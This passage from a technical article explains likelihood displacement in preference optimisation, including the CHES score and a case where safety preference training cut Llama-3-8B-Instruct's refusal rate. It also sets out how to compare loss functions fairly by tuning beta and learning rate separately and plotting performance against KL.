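In an invented example, each token's vector has two coordinates, one for negative meaning and one for casual tone. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving h in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. This improves the ranking of the pair, but "Yes" gains most, and "No" loses probability if "Yes" was already more likely than "Never". This happens because subtracting the two similar tokens removed the negative meaning they share.

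For longer responses, the researchers measure similarity with a score called CHES. With H⁺ and H⁻ as the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of each response, it is

H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

This has the same form as the condition under which gradient entanglement lowers the preferred response's probability, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Pairs with high scores are likely to cause displacement.

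In their main example, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. Two differently worded refusals would be the natural counterpart of "No" and "Never", since both responses refuse and they differ only in other ways.

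Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this and worked better than adding supervised training on the preferred responses, so in this case the choice of data mattered more than changing the objective. Logging losses, margins or gradient weights would not have revealed the failure, because the margins can widen as intended while the model becomes less safe.

### What a fair comparison has to control

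The four comparisons of loss curves differ in how much freedom they gave each loss:

| Study | Values of β | Learning rates | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | a sweep for each loss | 2 | win rate against KL at all checkpoints |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | at least 6 per method | 4 | best settings, with KL as a check |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3 per loss | 1 | win rate over one long run per loss |
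| Li and colleagues (full method) | 5 for Linear-DPO | 1 for Linear-DPO | best checkpoint against rivals' models |

Using the same β for every loss biases the comparison, because β has a different effect in each. At β = 0.1, the squared loss (z − 1)² reaches its minimum at a relative margin of 10, while DPO keeps widening the margin. After a long run at equal β, the DPO policy has therefore moved much further than the squared-loss policy, and comparing them reveals little about the effect of the loss's shape. Each loss needs its own β sweep, wide enough that the best value doesn't fall at the edge.

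The learning rate also needs to be tuned separately for each loss, since the gradient weights start at different values and shrink at different rates. AdamW and Adafactor rescale the update, while plain gradient descent doesn't, so a ranking of losses under one optimiser may not hold under another.

Whether a flat left-hand tail helps or hurts depends on how noisy the labels are. The main comparisons above used each dataset's labels unaltered, so losses that performed equally well there may not do so on much cleaner or noisier data. A study that varies the rate of flipped labels should also retune β at each rate, because flipped labels change the margin at which training settles under some losses but not others.

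The ranking of two losses can reverse as training continues. This happened in the runs by Agarwal and colleagues, where models trained with the two losses improved together until one collapsed. Comparing only the final checkpoints shows which loss works better for that number of training steps, but not for other training lengths.

The learning rate, β and the number of steps all change the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and performance first rises and then falls as that divergence grows. The most direct way to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of these settings is to plot performance against achieved KL for each loss, as Tang and colleagues did. If one loss's curve lies above another's, that loss performs better at the same KL. If the curves coincide and only their end points differ, the apparent advantage comes from stopping at a better KL. Researchers need to measure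 KL on responses the policy generates, because two policies with equal margins on the training pairs can differ widely in what they write.
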